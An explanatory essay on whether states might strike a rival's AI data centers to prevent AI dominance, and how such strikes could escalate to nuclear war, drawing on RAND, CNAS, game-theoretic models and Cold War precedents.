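# Preventive strikes over AI dominance and the risk of nuclear war

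## What a strike over AI dominance would be, and how to judge the danger

A preventive strike over AI dominance is an attack by one state on another's artificial intelligence (AI) program to stop it from gaining an irreversible lead. No known attack has fit this description. Researchers and officials discuss the possibility because the two leading countries in AI development, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and a conflict over AI could lead to their use.

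In the case that worries strategists most, a nuclear power's intelligence services report that a rival's AI project is pulling ahead of their own country's. Within a year or two, the rival may have systems that can find the country's missile submarines at sea or shoot down its missiles in flight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names both among the possible products of advanced AI. If the rival had such systems, the country's nuclear arsenal would no longer protect it, and its safety would depend on the rival's goodwill. Its leaders therefore consider attacking the data centers where the rival trains its AI. They might hack the project to sabotage it, cut the power or fire missiles. The rival, whose own nuclear arsenal still works, would then have to decide how to respond to an attack on its soil.

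### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but definitions differ on the level of performance required. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A government that resolved to act when its rival "reached AGI" would first need to choose a definition, since careful analysts using different ones could put the date far apart.

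Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account of how a state might develop it quickly is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because each generation of AI systems designs a better one, which then does the next round of research faster. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies, which would nominally do the work of a million researchers. They don't assume that progress would be a million times faster, but even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. Rendall and colleagues report skeptics' objection that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. This objection is especially strong for weapons, which have to be manufactured,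 but a rival state may be unwilling to rely on production being slow.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival could successfully resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for much the same thing, which would leave even a nuclear power defenseless. They distinguish it from a lesser superiority, in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still works.

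Nuclear deterrence between great powers rests on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. This requires each to have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, such as submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land. The fear of losing MAD is the motive for attacking a rival's data centers, but as long as MAD lasts, it also makes such an attack extremely dangerous.

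A strike over AI dominance would be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a threat that is expected to grow later, when no enemy attack is imminent. A preemptive strike is made because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent, as when one side sees the other fueling its missiles. The United States considered a preventive attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, warn that a crash American project to build superintelligence would be vulnerable to "preemptive attack", although in their example the United States is building a system and has no attack under way. Still, an intelligence explosion would make the distinction less clear, because a state that believed its rival was weeks away from being able to disarm it would feel as pressed for time as one expecting an imminent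 attack, even without evidence that the rival meant to attack.

### Why data centers are the target

A frontier data center houses the specialized chips on which a developer trains and runs its most capable AI models, along with the electricity supply, cooling and network links that keep the chips working. According to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, a conventional data center can occupy around 100,000 square feet, nearly two American football fields, and centers for advanced AI can be substantially larger.

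AI development depends on a limited number of such places because it needs computing power, or "compute". CNAS (2025) describes the current path to breakthrough AI as amassing vast amounts of compute in massive data centers. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who also cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Training a large model requires many thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so developers put the chips close together. Few companies can make these chips, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. An attacker who wants to slow a rival's AI by force would therefore look to data centers and chip factories, since software and ideas have no comparable physical footprint.

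AI data centers are hard to hide or move. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes them as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Damage to the power or cooling equipment can shut a site down even if every server is intact. *Data Center Warfare*, an analysis from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes the largest AI campuses as future high-value targets.

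Data centers have already come under attack in two wars in 2026. In March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, which housed supercomputers with American-designed AI chips. Militaries now regard computing facilities as worth attacking, as Doyle and Pashankar (2026) also observe in *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand*. But the attackers had motives other than AI dominance. Iranian state media justified the attack in Bahrain by the site's support for American military operations, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own facilities. Both attackers were also already at war, so neither case shows whether a state at peace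 would start a war to stop an AI project.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how machine intelligence might overtake human intelligence. He discusses preventive action by rivals of the leading AI project. Citing the book, Rendall and colleagues say that states have gone to war before when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They also draw on it in expecting the danger to be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

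Airstrikes on data centers became a subject of public debate in 2023 with an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs and the chip clusters that perform them, with a limit on computing power and no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also called for nuclear-armed allies to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

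Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticized Yudkowsky for wanting readers to fear a hypothetical death by AI more than the nuclear war his own proposal might cause. The article is right that he would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent death by AI, but its headline overstates his position, since accepting some risk of a war is different from preferring one. His proposal also differs from a strike over dominance in who would attack and why. He wanted governments to enforce a rule that bound them too, and he told them to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests. A state striking for dominance would bomb its rival's data centers while expanding its own. Both plans assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes of Yudkowsky's.

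National rivalry became central to arguments about such strikes in March 2025. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI, argued that great powers already live under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for sole AI dominance. By December, CNAS (2025) was describing a debate over AGI in which proposals went as far as "a nuclear deterrent-like policy of military preemption".

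*Superpowers and AGI* followed in August 2026, with Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, as lead author. It assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would then do. Stokes recommended that Washington use a simulated crisis to learn when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project, and he called bombs and missiles the most dangerous option. News coverage was sensational. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented that option as an instruction. Chinese state media responded as if to a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers and warned that such ideas can pass from think tanks into official policy. That reaction is a small piece of evidence that publishing even a hedged discussion of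 strikes can deepen the suspicions of the state it discusses.

### Who might strike whom

The United States and China are the main case, and either could be the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine China trying to stop an American crash program, while CNAS plans for an American attempt to stop China. Each country can find grounds for alarm in what the other's institutions publish. Anthropic, an American AI company, has argued that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028. Anthropic presents this as an aid to democracies and to safety talks with Chinese experts, but a planner in Beijing might read it as a deadline for acting before the lead is secure.

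An attacker need not be a serious competitor in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's project to be disabled if *any* rival judges the risk unacceptable. Russia is the obvious candidate. It has a large nuclear arsenal but has struggled to obtain advanced chips since invading Ukraine in 2022, so it has much to lose from someone else's breakthrough and little prospect of making one itself. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* also raises the question of what military options middle powers have for slowing the two leaders down. Such states have fewer options than China or the United States because they cannot respond to a rival's lead by trying to overtake it.

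### The questions to answer, in order

Whoever wants to judge the danger has to work through six questions.

1. Would a state want to strike? Its leaders would have to take superintelligence seriously, believe that the rival's lead was about to become permanent, and prefer the risks of attacking now to the risks of being weaker later.

2. Would its fear be justified? CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state must first turn the technology into usable power. A mistaken fear can start a war as easily as a sound one, so this question bears less on whether a strike happens than on the remedy. Better information can calm a false alarm. It would make a justified one worse.

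3. Could it see the moment? AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight. A state that cannot tell how far its rival has come might wait too long, or it might strike early on suspicion.

4. Could it succeed? Success here means a delay long enough to be worth the cost. The attacker's expectation drives the decision, and a strike that fails can still bring retaliation.

5. Would threats deter? Two threats pull in opposite directions. The threat of sabotage is supposed to stop the dangerous project, and the threat of retaliation is supposed to stop the saboteur. If the first works, there is nothing to bomb. If the second works, the project goes ahead. War comes when both fail.

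6. Would fighting turn nuclear? The answer depends on what the attacker hits and how the victim interprets it, and on whether either side can stop once people have died.

The overall probability is the product of the answers, each conditional on those before it. Suppose there are four steps: a state comes to want a strike, it concludes that the moment has arrived, it attacks despite the threats against it, and the fighting turns nuclear. If each step has an even chance given those before it, the overall probability is one in 16. If each has a one-in-five chance, it is one in 625. These figures are invented, but they show how fairly modest disagreements at each step can lead two reasonable people to very different estimates.

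The probabilities also depend on the kind of attack. TechRadar quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while he thinks missiles and bombs carry the most escalation risk. Covert sabotage is easier to order and deny than a bombing raid, and presumably less likely to draw a nuclear response. A single probability for "a strike" would mix the two, so an estimate needs a separate chain of probabilities for each.

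## Would a state have reason to strike?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that can foresee how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome without the fighting. A state alarmed by its rival's AI program could demand concessions instead of bombing data centers, and the rival would have good reason to offer some. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to settle because of a commitment problem, among other reasons. The problem is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power.

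Suppose that the United States is close to superintelligence and promises China that it will never use it for coercion. Even if the promise is sincere, no court could enforce it, a later president could break it, and China could not punish a breach once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage. China might therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has some chance of winning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different causes of war to this mechanism. Bargaining fails when power is about to shift so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can concede now would make up for what it could take later.

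Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, which might eventually ease the problem. But this help would come only once AGI had been built, so it is of little use to a state deciding whether to let that happen.

### When fighting now beats waiting

A simple model makes the condition exact. Two states share a prize worth 1 in the present period and in each of N later periods. The prize could represent territory, trade or political influence. If the states fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for all remaining periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but from the next period on, its probability of winning would be p − Δ. It would lose the same amount, c, from fighting at either time. Both states know all these numbers and value later periods as much as the present one.

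If the declining state fights now, it can expect p(N + 1) − c. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. After that, the rival has no need to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting, which is N(p − Δ) − c. War now is the better choice when

p(N + 1) − c > 1 + N(p − Δ) − c,

which simplifies to

p + NΔ > 1.

The losses from war drop out of the calculation because the declining state bears them either way, by fighting now or by accepting a worse settlement later. Its reason to strike then depends mainly on the size of the shift in power multiplied by the number of periods in which it would suffer from that shift. With ten later periods and an even chance of winning today, a drop of just over 5 percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to make it strike. States live through shifts of that size without going to war, so these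 assumptions predict war too readily. Between nuclear powers, the least realistic assumption is that the declining state bears the same losses from war whether it fights or waits. A state with no hope of winning later would give in and avoid those losses.

That is close to the situation people fear from superintelligence. Suppose the declining state still has an even chance today and there are still ten later periods, but it will have no chance at all afterwards, so Δ is 0.5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 and then submits. If it fights now, it can expect half of the prize's value over 11 periods, or 5.5, minus its expected losses from the war. Fighting is better only if those losses are below 4.5. If the only serious danger is a nuclear exchange, and an exchange would be a loss of 11, the value of the whole prize over all 11 periods, then the chance of an exchange must be below 4.5/11, or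 about 41 percent.

This is an illustration with invented numbers, and the threshold falls steeply when they change.

| Assumptions | Value of waiting | Value of striking, before nuclear costs | Highest chance of a nuclear exchange at which striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift is certain, and an exchange costs 11 | 1 | 5.5 | 41% |
| The shift is certain, and an exchange costs 110 | 1 | 5.5 | 4% |
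| The shift has a 20% chance, and an exchange costs 11 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| The shift is certain, a strike only delays it by two periods, and an exchange costs 11 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5% |

Doubt about the shift weakens the reason to strike more than proportionally. If the state gives the shift only a 20 percent chance, the 41 percent falls by more than four-fifths, to below 8 percent. In the four cases out of five where the shift never comes, a state that waits keeps half the prize in every later period as well as whatever its rival concedes today. At those odds, waiting is worth 1 + 0.8 × 5, or 5, and the advantage of striking shrinks to 0.5.

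The last row is the closest to an attack on data centers. War in the model settles everything permanently, but bombing a data center would not destroy the rival's state, scientists or chip designs. In that row, the strike is certain to work, and the attacker holds half the prize today and for two more periods. Even so, the attacker should accept only a small risk of nuclear war. A strike makes sense only if a leader believes that the shift is coming, that it will last, and that an attack would do more than postpone it.

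### Which beliefs raise the danger

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American policy research institute RAND, develops a framework for judging such motives and applies it to three scenarios. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables from the revised version, which are the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

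How AGI would shift the balance of power depends on how quickly it spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that has fallen behind can expect to catch up. But if AI improves itself and upsets the military balance before other states can react, a state that is behind may think it will have no later chance to catch up.

The effectiveness of an attack depends partly on how the rival builds its AI. An attack could set back a program that relies on a few enormous data centers more than one with dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so the RAND researchers recommend building the latter if AGI turns out to require computing on that scale. In weighing the possible harm to itself, the attacker would above all have to judge whether the fighting would stay limited, because an attack meant to save the country from subjugation makes no sense if it leads to a general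 war that destroys it.

A power shift alone doesn't give a state a motive to strike. The state must also see conflict as inevitable, where conflict means either an armed attack or extreme demands by the rival that has grown stronger. Britain, China and Russia would all be far weaker than a United States with superintelligence. China and Russia can't assume that the United States won't attack them, but Britain doesn't expect an attack, so it has no reason to bomb American data centers.

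Burdette and Demelash find the odds of attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Even then, they judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. Their other main finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They kept this finding in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

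In that case, the leader is more likely to attack than the state that has fallen behind, which reverses the usual scenario. The model's logic suggests two reasons. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that fears a rival's future AGI has only forecasts. The leader may also have gained better weapons and defenses, which would improve its chance of success and reduce the damage it expects from retaliation. If the United States developed AGI first, China's data centers could be in more danger than America's.

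No state has ever had AGI, so the judgment that war is unlikely cannot be based on past cases. Burdette and Demelash reason from theory and scenarios. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, doubts that the Cold War offers much reassurance. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing concepts, holding talks and building confidence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that saw its rival close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to act on incomplete information. Brundage adds that a huge gap in economic growth could cause similar alarm, even without a new weapon.

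Uncertainty can also restrain a government. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, says that not knowing what AGI will do may strengthen the pressure to act, but that leaders may avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. The figures in the table above support restraint, since a state that gives the shift a one-in-five chance should accept far less risk than one that is certain of it. That reasoning would not apply to a leader who regards subjugation as worse than any war.

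*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND simulations in which participants advised the US government after the apparent development of an AGI. Those who thought there was an advantage to getting AGI first recommended a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal processes. Participants faced no real consequences for their advice, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it gives a little support to the view that expectations about AGI affect how much risk people will accept.

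Clark concludes from the RAND framework that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become would be more willing to attack over it. Keeping them ignorant is a poor remedy, since it would leave them unprepared for everything else AI might do. But exaggerating a rival's lead when briefing governments on superintelligence could raise the risk of an attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to such proposals in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to secure their survival, and examine what follows.

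On those assumptions, a rational rival would see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent and so to its existence. It would hesitate to start a nuclear war, but it might expect a limited attack not to escalate, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that having non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely. The rival would also have to attack before the project was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States afterwards.

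They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find none of them satisfactory.

- Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means. But the usual argument for racing is that they have grasped it and are racing too.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need so much energy, equipment and expert labor that China would probably notice.
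- China might think its own chances of winning good enough that it would rather compete than fight. But then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Spying makes the dilemma worse. If China can steal American research, it can keep pace, and the United States gains little from racing. Security tight enough to stop the theft would leave China with one less alternative to force. It would also tend to concentrate the work in fewer places, which would make a single attack more effective.

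The argument is strong against anyone who expects a long American lead, a decisive result and a passive China all at once, but it is weaker as a forecast. Those expectations don't conflict if Washington races because it thinks Beijing will start competing later. And however valuable superintelligence is, a rational rival that feels threatened still has to believe that a strike would work and that it could contain the fighting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players did not face the real consequences of war.

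They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that holds back alone gets 0 while its rival gets 2. With these payoffs, restraint is stable once each side trusts the other to keep to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better to race whatever the other did. Which game fits depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. A government that thought it could control superintelligence, survive the race and win would rank victory above mutual restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a related result with a series of game-theoretic models, in which adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions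 for cooperation.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that leaders would follow this reasoning as far as a strike. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over the training of an AI model, which looks harmless from outside.

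They then qualify these doubts. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each conclude that it would win. And a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could lead to a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

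The Cuban missile crisis shows that a democratic leader may knowingly run an enormous risk of nuclear war, but not that he would launch a preventive strike. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. He was responding to missiles that his reconnaissance aircraft had photographed, and he still chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. He settled the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

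### Three attacks that never came

German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. But the closest precedents for a strike over AI are later cases in which a nuclear-armed state considered using force to stop a hostile rival from building or enlarging a nuclear arsenal.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those years Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for preventive war continued after the test. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

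Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. There were also military reasons against it. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948. The following year, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon found that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. In the model's terms, Washington had a poor chance of winning outright with tolerable losses, and it believed it had more time than it did.

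By 1963 the rising rival was China. The Kennedy administration studied sabotage and air strikes against Chinese nuclear facilities, and in July the American diplomat Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify an attack that carried great military risks or did great political damage. A strike might also miss important sites, and China could rebuild. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October.

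Washington had treated a nuclear-armed China as an exceptional danger. Robert Johnson's closer study found that the likely shift in power was smaller than expected, which removed much of the motive for a strike.

Five years later the Soviet Union faced a China that already had nuclear weapons. The two armies fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it would disapprove. Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and it might have faced a long war against a country with a far larger population. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai in Beijing, and border talks began the next month. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that fear of a Soviet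 nuclear attack helped persuade China to negotiate. Historians cannot say how close Moscow came to ordering a strike, and some of the threats may have been meant only to force those talks.

These cases count against the idea that nuclear powers readily attack rising rivals. In each, leaders doubted that a strike would solve the problem and feared a wider war. But the rival's growth threatened them less than superintelligence might. Washington and Moscow could expect to keep their own nuclear deterrents however many weapons a rival built, so waiting would make the world more dangerous but would not force them to submit. A government that expected to lose its deterrent would have a much stronger reason to fight. It would also need to be confident of that loss before striking, and the American fears of 1963 show how easily a government can overestimate what a rival's new technology will do.

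### What Washington and Beijing believe

American leaders have heard the argument that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a first cyber strike so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Donald Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues in September 2026.

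A slogan about winning could equally describe a contest over markets and prestige, so it doesn't show that Trump expects the loser to end up defenseless. US policy suggests a less extreme belief. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, allowing the American company Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that Chinese AGI would end American independence would be unlikely to let China buy the means of building it.

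The evidence on China is thinner and more mixed. An August 2026 CNAS study considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the reality is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

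Rendall and colleagues note that this describes China's public behavior. A government planning a secret crash program would have good reason to talk about practical applications. But they see little of the secrecy and technology control that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

A country can also fear a rival's superintelligence without trying to build its own. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that China will probably follow American AI closely and that American projects are unlikely to keep its spies out. But it also reports that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, will scale up to superintelligence. While that skepticism lasts, it weakens China's motive to strike. If it proved wrong, Chinese leaders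 might recognize the danger late and have little time to consider options other than force.

American rhetoric could bring that moment forward. Katzke and Futerman point to an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official could dismiss that goal as boasting only for as long as they doubted that the technology could achieve it.

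So far, little public evidence suggests that either government holds all the beliefs that would make a strike attractive. Leaders could expect AGI to transform the economy and still see no reason for war, as long as they remained sure they could retaliate against a nuclear attack.

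## Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear power?

To take away a rival's ability to retaliate, the leader in AI would have to stop nearly every surviving warhead from reaching its cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The leader could destroy the rival's weapons in a surprise attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires. It could also combine the three.

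### The arsenals

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026, the same team estimated Russia's at about 4,400. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates China's at about 620.

| | Warheads in stockpile | Missile submarines | Road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles |
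|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 14 | 0 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 | 198 |
| China | 620 | 6 | 132 |

The counts of Russian submarines and launchers come from *Current status*, a running tally of the country's strategic forces, and the Chinese counts come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*. The United States and Russia together hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the treaty that capped their deployed weapons, expired in February 2026.

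China looks the most exposed of the three. It has the smallest arsenal, and Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. But the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos.

An attacker knows where silos are but needs an almost direct hit to destroy one, and the owner may fire the missile inside before the attacking warhead lands. Submarines and mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found, so they survive only by hiding.

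### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of ships and waves. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently without either crew hearing the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the feared breakthrough a "transparent ocean". AI might achieve it by combining signals too faint to be useful alone, such as a trace of engine noise, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, and a slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that he says could detect a submarine down to 200 meters in clear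 weather. The satellites would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

To destroy a rival's submarines in a first strike, an attacker would need the submarines on patrol to leave detectable traces, and it would need enough sensors to pick up those traces across tens of millions of square miles. It would also have to keep tracking every submarine until it was ready to sink them all at once. Winter-Levy points out that most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

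The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines close to home behind its defenses. Andrew Lim, a researcher whom Fearon quotes, suggests moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy navy could not reach them. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

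Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the Navy never came close to finding every submarine, and a single surviving submarine would have been enough to make an attack ruinous for the United States. China's ballistic missile submarines carry 12 missiles each, and each missile has a warhead of several hundred kilotons.

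### Tracking mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile from one hiding place to another. Suppose a satellite photographs one as it sets off at 60 kilometers an hour. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of that spot, an area of about 314 square kilometers if it can drive in any direction. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the area is nine times as large. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so it runs out of warheads if its information is old.

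AI would help an attacker by shortening the time between photographing a launcher and working out where to aim. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. Firing missiles on a low path from a submarine near the coast would also shorten the time between aiming and impact. Pimpale says these missiles could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes.

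Most of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker must search. Crews can drive through tunnels and under netting, or send out decoy trucks. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage, though this would be provocative.

AI could improve decoys as well as the search for hidden launchers. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to help deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine", which would let nuclear deterrence hold. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a weapon that could undermine deterrence by masking an attacker's intentions. Both uses make sense, since confusion protects a hidden launcher but can also hide preparations for an attack.

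### Why 95 percent is not enough

If an attacker has the same independent probability p of destroying each of n launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ. With 100 launchers and a 95 percent chance of destroying each, that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | No survivors among 100 | Among China's 132 | Among Russia's 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
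| 99% | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 88% | 82% |

Strikes on different launchers are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Suppose the chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers is still 95 percent, but only one thing can go wrong, a software fault that would make every shot miss. The attacker then has a 95 percent chance of destroying all the launchers and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. On average five launchers survive, as before, but complete success and complete failure are both far more likely.

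China's warhead storage system is one such shared weakness. The Washington Times reported in March 2026 on a US Air Force institute's study of a central facility in the Qinling Mountains that sends out warheads by rail or road. Destroying the facility and the routes out of it might leave many launchers without warheads. But the first explosions would warn the remaining crews, who could scatter or fire, so any launcher the attacker did not hit immediately would become harder to destroy.

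The attacker also could not be sure of its odds. To be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than one launcher in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss. James Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, makes this difficulty central to his skeptical case in his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House volume. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. AI might produce better simulations, but it would be very hard to verify that they were better.

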